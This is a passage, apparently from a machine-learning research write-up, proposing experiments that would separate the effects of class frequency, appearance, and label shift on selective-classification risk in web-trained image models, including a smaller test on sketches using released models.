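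The researchers would keep every image's true class in the label set and use one confidence score and one threshold throughout. They would report coverage and selective risk for each combination of class frequency and appearance, and the NAURC to show whether the ranking or only the threshold had failed. If selective risk depended mainly on appearance among classes that were equally common in training, covariate shift would still be a real problem for web-trained models. If it depended mainly on class frequency, many errors that now look like covariate shift would come from classes that were rare in training. Repeating the test with the same images in different class proportions would show how much label shift adds, which is the part of Han and colleagues' claim that their experiments do not settle.

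A smaller version of the experiment needs no new training, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their models, including one trained only on photographs and one trained on an equally large random sample of the web. Running both on the same sketches, with the same label list and confidence score, would show whether a selector abstains more often when the model was trained on almost no drawings, or accepts the additional wrong answers.
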